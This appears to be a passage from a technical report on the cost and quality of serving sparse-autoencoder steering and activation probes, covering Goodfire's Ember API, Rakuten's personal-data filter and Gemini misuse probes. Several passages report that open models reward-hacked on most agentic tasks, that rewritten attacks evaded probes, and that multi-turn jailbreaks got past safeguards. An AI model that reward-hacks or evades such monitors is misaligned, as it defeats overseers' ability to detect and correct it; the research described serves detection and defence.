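3. The software computes the gate, g = σ((u − τ)/T), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
4. It adds gαv to every prompt token, including those that represent the image, where α is the maximum strength.
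5. The model finishes prefill and generates its answer with no further edits.

The constant τ is halfway between the average values of u on answerable and unanswerable questions, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets σ(2), or 88% of the full strength, and a typical answerable one gets σ(−2), or 12%. The gate never switches the edit off completely, so f is 1 in the cost formula.

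On the UNK-VQA benchmark, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. The method worked less well when the question made sense but the correct option was missing, handling 30.2% of question pairs correctly, compared with 41.3% for rejecting answers in which the model had low confidence.

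#### The timing test

The researchers timed ten UNK-VQA questions over five rounds, after a warm-up. Steering increased the time per round from 839 to 847 milliseconds, or 1.0%, and encoding accounted for 2.1 of the extra 8 milliseconds. Peak GPU memory rose from 14.8 to 15.3 GiB because the code kept the encoder and decoder loaded. Attaching the hook took 2.9 seconds, once per session.

Five rounds per setting are too few to measure such a small slowdown precisely. The standard deviations were 11 and 12 milliseconds, larger than the difference. A 95% confidence interval for the added time runs from about −9 to 25 milliseconds, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to 3%.

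The prompts also asked for a single letter, so the test included almost no decoding. The percentage overhead should fall for longer answers, because the edit ends before generation starts. An extra 0.8 milliseconds per question would be about 0.01% of the time for a 300-token answer that takes 7.5 seconds. The test did not measure the effect of the extra memory on a full server, or the overhead of a gate that reads every generated token, which would add time throughout the answer.

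Steering can still work on longer answers. On maths problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens from Qwen3.5-2B, it raised the harmonic mean from 71.1% to 77.6%. It didn't help with questions that required combining several pieces of evidence. *Dr. No* suggests that the missing information becomes apparent only during the reasoning, after the gate has run.

#### Using it on a real server

The gate conflicts with two common serving optimisations. Its value depends on the last prompt token, but the edit applies to all the earlier tokens. If the engine splits a long prompt into chunks, the first chunks pass through every layer before the gate's value is known. Prefix caching has a similar problem, because the right edit to a shared system prompt depends on the question that follows it. A server could edit only the last chunk, or only the tokens after the shared prompt, but the operator would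 have to test whether that is enough.

The memory overhead would be easier to reduce. The steering vector is fixed apart from its strength, so the decoder isn't needed at inference. If a fixed threshold could replace TopK, the gate would need only three encoder rows. These rows and the vector take 33 KB at 16 bits, compared with 512 MiB for the whole dictionary.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

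The best-documented production use of an SAE only reads features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) described a filter for AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further.

The filter runs each message through a "sidecar", a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that is separate from the model answering the user, and takes the activations after layer 12. It uses only the sparse autoencoder's encoder, which has 32,768 latents, to convert these activations into features. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) then uses the features to label each token.

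A sidecar lets the company leave its main inference engine unchanged, and it works even if the main model is available only through an API. But it needs its own GPU memory and its own pass over each message. If the main model had 70 billion parameters, a full pass through the sidecar would take about 11% as much arithmetic per token as the main model, while running an encoder on the main model's own activations would take less than 1%. Stopping the sidecar after layer 12 would cut its computation by more than half, and the encoder would then add about 5% to what remained.

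The SAE classifier reached an F1 score of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted to do the same task. F1 combines the share of personal details found with the share of detections that were correct. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also draw out such information.

Larger language models performed about as well as the classifier, but the filter cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's customer story gives the low end of this range as 15 times cheaper instead of 10. Most of the saving comes from using a small model that doesn't have to generate text. Goodfire says classifiers that read the sidecar's raw activations without an SAE save the same amount.

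The SAE's advantage was accuracy on real messages. Rakuten couldn't use customers' personal data for training, so Goodfire trained every classifier on synthetic examples. The SAE version lost much less accuracy on production data than the raw-activation version did. This surprised Goodfire, since earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. Goodfire suggests possible reasons, including the Japanese text, the unusually large difference between training and real data, and a fairly narrow dictionary.

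A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, was even cheaper to run. It matched the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal details and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for the SAE on the grounds that a company can add new classifiers to the same sidecar without retraining it or affecting the existing ones. That argument is reasonable if the company has dozens of rules to enforce, but weak if it only needs to find personal data.

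### Probes on raw activations

A linear probe multiplies the activation by one learned vector and adds a bias, which is the same arithmetic as one encoder row. If an operator has labelled examples of what to detect, a probe can replace a 65,536-row encoder with a single row.

Google uses probes in its live Gemini service to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language-model classifier, because Gemini has already computed the activations they read.

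Long prompts were the main difficulty. The table shows results for ordinary coding requests and attacks, with long prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
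| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt hides a short attack, while taking the highest score produces many more false alarms. Any gate that reads SAE latents also has to combine tokens, so it could fail in the same ways. The attention probe, a small neural network that weights tokens within each window, largely avoids both problems, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

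Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in conditional steering, the total cost depends on how often the second step runs, but here that step is a call to the language model instead of an edit. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlapped. When choosing the probe's threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are so rare.

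Using a probe to choose what a language model reviews saves much less when the behaviour is common. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), three open models cheated on 50–96% of their attempts at agentic tasks, so even a perfect probe would send at least half of those attempts to the language model. Goodfire instead proposes acting on the probe directly, for example by pausing the run. It built its probes from differences in average activations on simple synthetic code examples, which requires no dictionary. The probes caught cheating that monitors reading the model's written reasoning missed.

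Raw activations also give better accuracy than SAE features in most comparisons. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Newer SAE designs haven't clearly changed this. The dictionaries in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on one benchmark but were only marginally better on a broader set of 113 classification datasets, where earlier work had found little benefit from SAE features.

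A dictionary is most useful when the operator doesn't know what to look for or has no labelled examples. It can also help explain a classifier's decisions. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), an SAE-based probe for sycophancy was less accurate than a probe on raw activations, but it used only a handful of latents that people could inspect, while the raw probe spread its weights over thousands of entries.

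The evidence that steering works better with an SAE is mixed. *Dr. No* also tested a direction computed from raw activations. This direction scored 38.2% on UNK-VQA, almost the same as the SAE's 38.7%, but only 40.3% on the paired benchmark, where the SAE scored 44.4%.

An operator who wants an explanation as well as detection that takes little compute can run a raw probe on all traffic and save the flagged conversations. A separate machine can then run the full dictionary on those conversations, so the encoder takes no memory from the main server. If the probe flags 1% of requests, the encoder runs on only 1% of the traffic.

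## Hosted feature steering and the price of a steered token

Most services that have let the public steer a language model by its features were research demonstrations. Goodfire launched Ember, its attempt to sell steering by the token, in December 2024 and deprecated the API about 14 months later. No operator has published how much steering added to its serving costs, so an estimate of the price has to start from throughput losses researchers measured on other servers.

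### From one fixed feature to a choice of thousands

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) introduced a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors to claude.ai could reach it by clicking a bridge logo. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic kept the model online for 24 hours and stressed that it had changed the activations directly, without a system prompt or fine-tuning.

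Golden Gate Claude used about the easiest kind of steering to serve. Everyone who clicked its logo got the same edit, so steered requests could share cached prompts with each other. Anthropic didn't describe its serving setup, so we don't know whether the steered model shared servers with the ordinary one.

Goodfire's September 2024 preview let users pick their own features in a chat interface for Llama 3 8B. Users first had to find features that mattered, and Goodfire used gradients to suggest some. Its software took the model's score for one predicted token, subtracted the average score over all tokens, and calculated how strongly each feature at each position affected the difference. It then summed each feature's effects over positions and listed the features with the strongest totals.

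Finding a feature this way takes far more computation than changing it. The gradient has to pass back through the 13 layers above the SAE, which takes about as much arithmetic as running them forward, or 40% of a full forward pass over the conversation. The software also has to keep intermediate results that an inference engine would normally discard. A user who already knows which feature to change can skip both steps.

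Neuronpedia, the public feature catalogue, has also hosted steering on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced support for Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary. Researchers could look up one feature's values on their own text or ask for the most active features, and Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. A batch request for feature values could contain at most four prompts of 256 tokens each, which is enough for many experiments but too little for a product with long conversations.

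The largest model in a public demonstration was the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, which Goodfire steered while the model was still reasoning.

### What an Ember call did

Ember went on sale with support for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In its launch post, Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among its users.

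In Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a developer creates a "variant", which starts as an ordinary Llama model, and then looks for features to change. Auto Steer picks the features and their strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour. The developer can also search the feature labels by meaning, or find the features that distinguish two sets of examples.

Developers can make edits conditional. In the guide's example, one rule makes the model funnier whenever the pirate features are active, and a second stops the answer if those features rise above 0.75. If the developer doesn't know which features should trigger a rule, Ember can build the condition from a word. In the example, it uses five features for "pirates".

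Goodfire didn't publish Ember's internal design, but the earlier operation counts give the minimum computation each kind of request would need with a ReLU dictionary.

| Request | Result | Least computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | Features with matching labels | A text search, without running Llama |
| Contrastive search | Features that distinguish two sets of examples | Prefill and the full encoder on every example |
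| `variant.set` | A feature raised by a fixed amount | One decoder column |
| `set_when` | An edit that applies under a condition | The condition's encoder rows, plus the edit |
| `abort_when` | An answer that stops under a condition | The condition's encoder rows |
| `inspect` | The most active features in a conversation | Prefill and the full encoder |

A developer could save a variant as JSON, a plain-text data format, and load it later. Ember also accepted requests from OpenAI's software library. The developer named the ordinary base model in the request and put the steering settings in an extra field. Ember therefore didn't need a separate copy of Llama for each customer, but the server had to apply the right edits to each request.

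Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* promoted this flexibility with the example of a company whose ten customer segments each want a different level of conciseness and technical detail. The company could adjust features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. This would also use much less GPU memory than ten fully fine-tuned models, though LoRA adapters offer much of the same saving.

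### What Ember charged

Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* lists closed-beta rates of $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, with input and output tokens at the same price. Developers who collected features from a message paid only for its input tokens, which makes sense because that work needs no decoding. Goodfire listed no surcharge for steering and expected to change the prices before a public launch. Neither the price list nor the quickstart gives rate limits.

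Cerebras, which runs models on its own chips, offered the same two models without steering. Its *Exploration Tier Details* lists August 2025 prices of $0.10 per million tokens for the 8B model. The 70B model cost $0.85 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

| 1,000 requests, each with 1,000 input and 300 output tokens | Ember trial price | Cerebras price |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.23 | $0.13 |
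| Llama 3.3 70B | $1.14 | $1.21 |

Ember was nearly twice as expensive for the small model and slightly cheaper for the large one. If steering had added much to the price, Ember should have been more expensive for both. But these prices are weak evidence about cost, because the companies used different hardware and Goodfire may have subsidised its trial.

### The claim about jailbreaks

At Ember's launch, Goodfire said that conditional steering could make a model much more resistant to jailbreaks "without affecting performance, latency or cost". The method detects a jailbreak pattern and turns up a refusal feature. Goodfire cited a test on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset and a notebook with code. The launch post's text gives no figures for successful attacks, wrongly refused requests, response times or serving costs.

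The arithmetic roughly supports the latency and cost claims. Checking a condition on five features and editing one would take about 49,000 multiply-adds per token in Llama 3.3 70B, or 0.00007% of the model's own computation. Launching the extra kernels would take longer than the arithmetic, but Blum and colleagues found that compiled edits of this size reduced throughput by only about 2%. Refusals are also usually shorter than the answers an attacker wants, so a successful defence would save some decoding.

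However, this depends on the software. Checking the condition with a full encoder on each of four GPUs would add about 3% to the arithmetic, and running the model in eager mode could more than double the time per token. Goodfire didn't say which approach Ember used.

Goodfire's claim about performance depends on how often the condition fires on harmless requests. The Refusal Clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by 3.6 percentage points, while the gate in *REINS* changed only 0.1% of answers to general questions. A good detector can come close to what Goodfire promised, but Goodfire would have needed to publish results on ordinary requests as well as attacks to show that Ember's detector did.

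Goodfire was more cautious about classifiers in its launch post. It had built a decision tree from three features that classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. It wrote that such classifiers "may offer advantages in speed and cost" over prompting and fine-tuning, but again gave no measurements.

### The end of the API

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to several of its older posts saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. The notice gives no reason, and the company doesn't appear to have explained the decision elsewhere. High serving costs, weak demand, or a wish to put its engineers on other products could each explain it, and the public record doesn't favor any of the three.

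Goodfire was still interested in steering and published its account of steering Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month. Its researchers questioned the need for dictionaries only later, so that doesn't explain the decision either. In October 2026, Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of first training an SAE to untangle them.

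Goodfire now sells tools for developing models. When it announced a funding round in February 2026, it described a "model design environment" that it used with customers to understand, improve and monitor their models. Its current product, Silico, combines a workspace for training and debugging with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Customers have to request access. According to Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can install an enterprise version on their own infrastructure.

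Investors and competitors still see value in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches.

Goodfire released the dictionaries behind Ember in January 2025, so anyone with enough GPUs can still run them even though the API is no longer available. They must pay for the hardware, including the hours when nobody is using it.

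### From slowdown to price

Suppose a server costs C dollars per hour and produces T tokens per hour when it is full. Each token then costs C/T. If steering reduces throughput by a share s, the same hardware produces T(1 − s) tokens, and the cost per token rises by

1/(1 − s) − 1

The cost per token rises by a larger percentage than throughput falls, and the gap widens as the loss grows. A 2% loss in throughput raises the cost by about 2.04%, while a 50% loss doubles it.

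The table applies this to the earlier example of a server that generates 2,560 tokens per second. The figures are for a 70B model on four GPUs at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, and they exclude prefill. A different rental price would change every dollar figure in proportion but would not affect the percentages.

| Throughput loss | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens | Increase in cost |
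|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | $1.30 | – |
| 2% | 2,509 | $1.33 | 2.0% |
| 9% | 2,330 | $1.43 | 9.9% |
| 29.9% | 1,795 | $1.86 | 42.7% |
| 85% | 384 | $8.68 | 567% |

The 2% row is close to the average loss for simple compiled edits in ORIGAMI. An SAE on one layer might cause a loss of up to about 9%, and the largest loss with SAEs on five layers was 29.9%. The last row is the smallest loss that Blum and colleagues measured for the two research libraries. The largest loss they measured, 99.8%, would make each token 500 times as expensive.

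Even with the 29.9% loss, a 300-token answer would cost only 0.056 cents instead of 0.039. An operator that generates a million such answers a day on full servers would pay about $8 more per day with a 2% loss, $39 more with a 9% loss, and $167 more with a 29.9% loss, or about $61,000 a year in the last case.

Reading activations from a large model during prefill can cost less than generating text with a much smaller one. Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $0.48 per million tokens, or about $1,400 for all 3 billion tokens in the run.

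#### Who pays when few requests use steering

These averages assume that every request benefits from the SAE. If the SAE runs on every step but only one request in ten uses it, the other nine become more expensive too. A 9% loss in throughput raises the cost of every token on the server by 9.9%. Charging all of that increase to the steered tenth would add 99% to the price of a steered token. With a simple edit and a 2% loss, the surcharge would be about 20%.

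An operator could instead put steered requests on separate servers, so that the SAE doesn't slow down ordinary users' requests. This works well if steering is popular enough to fill those servers, but otherwise the idle GPUs can easily cost more than the slowdown.

### Idle servers and rarely used models

On a server with spare capacity, steering may not raise the cost per token, because the operator pays the same rent for the same number of tokens. The next table shows the cost per million output tokens on the same hypothetical server at different levels of demand.

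| Demand, as a share of unsteered capacity | No SAE | 9% loss | 29.9% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.30 | $1.43 | $1.86 |
| 80% | $1.63 | $1.63 | $1.86 |
| 50% | $2.60 | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| 5% | $26.04 | $26.04 | $26.04 |

When demand is at 80% of capacity, a 9% loss uses up only spare capacity, but a 29.9% loss leaves the server unable to keep up, so the operator has to turn requests away or rent more GPUs. The operator needs enough capacity for peak demand, not just average demand, because a server that is half full over the day may be completely full every afternoon.

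Large providers add and remove servers to keep utilisation high, so they can't count on idle capacity to absorb lost throughput and soon have to rent more servers. A fleet of 100 full servers would need 103 after a 2% loss, 110 after a 9% loss and 143 after a 29.9% loss. A company using half the capacity of a single server would still need only that server in all three cases.

For a rarely used model, low utilisation raises the cost per token much more than the SAE does. A fall from full demand to 5% makes each token 20 times as expensive, whereas the worst SAE result in the table adds less than half to the cost. A specialised steering service is especially vulnerable because it needs GPUs for its own copy of the model, which may have few users.

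Renting four GPUs at $3 each per hour costs $8,640 over 30 days. At Ember's trial price of $0.88 per million tokens, a service would have to sell 9.8 billion input and output tokens in that time to cover the rent, an average of about 3,800 tokens per second. At a tenth of that traffic, each million tokens would cost $8.80 to serve, ten times the price. Goodfire hasn't published Ember's traffic or hardware costs, so this calculation can't show whether Ember made or lost money.

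The operator could improve these numbers by serving ordinary requests on the same GPUs. This works better with simple steering edits than with a full sparse autoencoder dictionary, which takes up memory that all the requests share.

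## Output quality and cheaper ways to get the same effect

A steering edit that adds 2% to serving costs is a poor bargain if it makes one in seven correct answers wrong. Researchers have measured losses of that size on small open models, even on questions unrelated to the steered concept. A short instruction in the prompt often works better and does less damage, so it makes sense to try one before building a system to serve the edit.

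### Refusal steering and benchmark scores

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after layer 6, then recorded which latents fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 fired on at least two tokens. The team clamped the activations of candidates from this group at 12 and kept the latent that raised refusals most consistently on a sample of 250 other prompts.

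They added the reconstruction error back after each edit, so the losses below come from the steering and not from a poor reconstruction.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
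| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing would score 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Many of the safe prompts resemble jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong refusals than the table shows.

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its responses to benchmark questions. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the other options. Steering features unrelated to safety can also reduce accuracy, and amplifying a latent for Western philosophy could lower scores even further. One steered answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

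Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. The reported refusal rate for harmless questions in XSTest, another refusal test, also rose from 8% to 60.65%. The 60.65% is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the unrounded GSM8K score and doesn't correspond to a whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

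These losses can raise the cost of a correct answer far more than the extra computation does. Suppose the edit raises the cost per token by 2% and answers stay the same length. Clamping the latent to 10 then makes each correct GSM8K answer from Phi-3 Mini cost 20% more, almost entirely because more answers are wrong. Clamping it to 12 makes a correct answer cost about 2.4 times as much as it would without the edit.

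The safety instruction had almost no effect on benchmark scores. It was less effective than steering at stopping single harmful prompts, but on average it stopped more multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks asking about Molotov cocktails were an exception, succeeding 96.6% of the time with the instruction and 45.5% with the latent clamped to 12. An operator could also steer only when a classifier is unsure about a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The gate in *REINS* shows that a good condition for when to steer can remove most of the damage to ordinary answers.

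### Strength and side effects

Steering doesn't always lower benchmark scores this much. In a 2024 test of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that the same range of steering strengths had little effect on MMLU scores whichever feature was steered. Claude 3 Sonnet is presumably far larger than Phi-3 Mini, and Anthropic's dictionaries were much wider than the one O'Brien and colleagues used, but nobody has tested whether either difference explains the gap.

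Steering strengths that are safe on MMLU may still damage written answers. In the pirate example, the answers became less factual as the strength rose, and Goodfire doesn't know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in November 2026 to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by steering. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. Operators should therefore test edits on the kind of text their service produces.

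The right strength also depends on the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but had no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. A strength of 11 made the model include the tower in its business ideas, but turned its answer to the first question into repetitive nonsense. A server that applies one strength to every request will therefore steer some answers too weakly and make others unusable.

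Steering with a feature labelled as a useful skill may not improve that skill. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the three features of a Gemma 3 12B dictionary that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They added each feature's direction at twice the feature's highest observed value, which leaves the reconstruction error in place, and tested the model on competition maths (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

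| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or negative, which understates the GPQA results. Two of the features pushed the model below the score it would get by guessing among GPQA's four options, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. The AIME differences are less certain because they would amount to only two and five questions on a 30-question test.

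The features were probably poor choices for this purpose. Depending on the model and layer, between 45% and 90% of the top candidates fired when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text with no reasoning in it. Such features may track the vocabulary of reasoning, so amplifying them can make the model use that vocabulary without reasoning any better. The steering test also used only one strength, so a weaker edit might have done less harm.

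Combining features may also produce unexpected behaviour. Hewitt (2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*) trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but produce an unrelated behaviour when added together. He also trained a single vector that produces four different behaviours at four strengths. He optimised these vectors to behave this way, so SAE directions may rarely do the same. Still, if a service lets users mix features, testing two edits separately doesn't guarantee that they will be safe together.

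### The overhead of a prompt

A steering prompt needs no change to the engine, but the model has to attend to the prompt's tokens every time it generates a new token. *On representation steering* argues that this overhead is negligible, but its figures are inconsistent with each other. For a context of about 16,000 tokens, the extra computation for a 50-token prompt is 0.0001% in the text, 0.008% in the table and 0.014% by the formula on the same page. For a 400-token prompt, the figures are 0.001%, 0.06% and 0.11%. The text's figures are close to the formula's if read as fractions, so their percentage signs are probably a mistake.

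The formula itself underestimates the overhead, because it includes only one small attention head per layer, while a model of this size typically has 32 larger ones. Counting all the heads in Llama 3.1 8B gives overheads of about 0.11% and 0.85% for the same prompts and context. These figures are still small, but several times larger than any of the published estimates.

In each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, attending to one earlier token takes 8,192 multiply-adds to compare it with the new token and another 8,192 to add its weighted value vector to the output. The total over 80 layers is about 1.3 million. The next table compares the compute used by prompts and SAE operations. Its total for the model excludes the rest of the context.

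| Addition to Llama 3.3 70B | Multiply-adds per generated token | Share of the model's arithmetic | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token prompt | 66 million | 0.09% | 16 MB |
| 400-token prompt | 524 million | 0.74% | 131 MB |
| One steering vector | 8,192 | about 0% | 16 KB |
| Full encoder, 65,536 latents | 537 million | 0.76% | 1.07 GB |

A 400-token prompt takes almost as much arithmetic per token as Goodfire's full encoder, and on a busy server it can require more memory reads. The engine reads the encoder once per batch, but engines often read the prompt's keys and values separately for each request, even when prefix caching stores only one copy. In that case, a 400-token prompt adds 8.4 GB of memory reads to each decode step for a batch of 64 requests. If the requests average 2,000 tokens, that is about 5% more data, compared with 0.6% for either a 50-token prompt or the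 encoder.

A short prompt has two other advantages over steering. The operator can place it after a shared system prompt, so users can still share the system prompt's cache. In the earlier example of 100 users, a separate 50-token instruction for each user would add about 1.6 GB of KV cache, whereas steering every token would require 50 to 131 GB for the system prompt. A prompt also works with speculative decoding, because the draft model receives the same instruction.

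Users can defeat prompts more easily than steering. *On representation steering* describes RePS, a trained steering method that suppresses concepts better than ordinary fine-tuning objectives do on the larger Gemma 3 models, and resists jailbreaks that get past a prompt. An operator who needs a restriction to hold when users try to talk the model out of it has good reason to test steering, even if prompting works better on ordinary requests.

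### Fine-tuning and plain steering vectors

AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, compares these methods on one task, in which the model has to work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

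*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints the AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B and adds new results. The table lists these scores for edits at layers 20 and 31 of 42, along with the work each method requires.

| Method | Preparation for each concept | Work per generated token | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write an instruction | Attend to the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
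| LoReFT | Train on examples | None, if it edits only the prompt | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Train on examples | None, if merged into the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | Average activations on two sets of examples | Add one vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench's result | Find a feature by its label | Add one vector | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, selected features | Find a feature and test its effect | Add one vector, if the strength is fixed | 0.546 | 0.470 |

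LoReFT is a form of representation fine-tuning, which trains a small edit to the model's activations instead of changing its weights. DiffMean takes the average activation on text with a concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the difference as a steering vector.

Steering with DiffMean or an SAE direction takes the same amount of work at run time, because the server adds one vector either way and never loads the dictionary. The choice depends on how much preparation each needs and how well it steers. DiffMean needs examples of every concept, though a hundred or so may be enough. A dictionary takes far more work to train and label, but can then supply thousands of directions. The operator avoids most of that work if a suitable dictionary has already been published, as Goodfire has done for two Llama models.

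A merged LoRA adapter is the cheapest of these methods to run for a company that wants the same behaviour in every answer. The company trains it once, adds it to the weights and serves the model as usual. When each user has different settings, a steering vector takes less memory than an adapter and allows more of the prompt's cache to be shared.

An operator can also build a steering edit into the weights without training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) examines how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the maths performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, by rewriting some of its weights. The edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. It is therefore close to Kalajdzievski's merged edit and adds no time per token. Qwen tended to get stuck in loops, so Astra built the direction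 from short synthetic examples with and without repetition.

AxBench measures only how well methods insert concepts, and its original tests covered two Gemma 2 models, so its ranking may not apply to suppressing a concept or to much larger models. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, which repeated part of the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a simple instruction to mention the tower also worked better than SAE steering.

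The steered answers in that experiment were also uneven in quality. At the best strength for adding one direction, the average ratings were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.0, but the individual answers' overall scores averaged only about 0.45 because many answers got a 0 on at least one criterion. Steering several Eiffel Tower features together helped very little.

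### Choosing better features and dictionaries

Poor feature choice explains some of the low SAE scores in AxBench. People usually pick a feature by reading the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad and colleagues amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words most closely associated with the feature's decoder column become more likely. They use the result to give each feature an output score and discard features with low scores.

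They report that this improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three over AxBench's published scores. However, their own unfiltered features already beat those scores, with 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Selection improved on the unfiltered features by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain must come from other differences in the method or the evaluation.

Filtering also makes the average look better by dropping the features that are hardest to steer. In a sample of Gemma 2 features, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60%, and the best AxBench scores came from a higher threshold of 0.1. A company that needs a few reliable features can accept this. A service that offers users the whole dictionary would have to withdraw most of it or warn users that many features don't steer well.

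Arad and colleagues' method may understate what SAE directions can do. They pass the SAE's edited reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding back the reconstruction error, so part of the quality loss may come from replacing the original activations. They also scale each edit by the largest latent value, which requires running the full encoder. A server could instead add only the feature's decoder column at a fixed strength, but the operator would have to check that the scores don't drop.

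Computing the output scores for all 65,536 latents in Goodfire's 70B dictionary would take roughly two and a half GPU-minutes at an A100's peak speed. The neutral prompt is about five tokens long, so the full test processes about 330,000 tokens. Feature labels are a poor substitute for this test. In a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, and in each group only one feature steered the model's answer.

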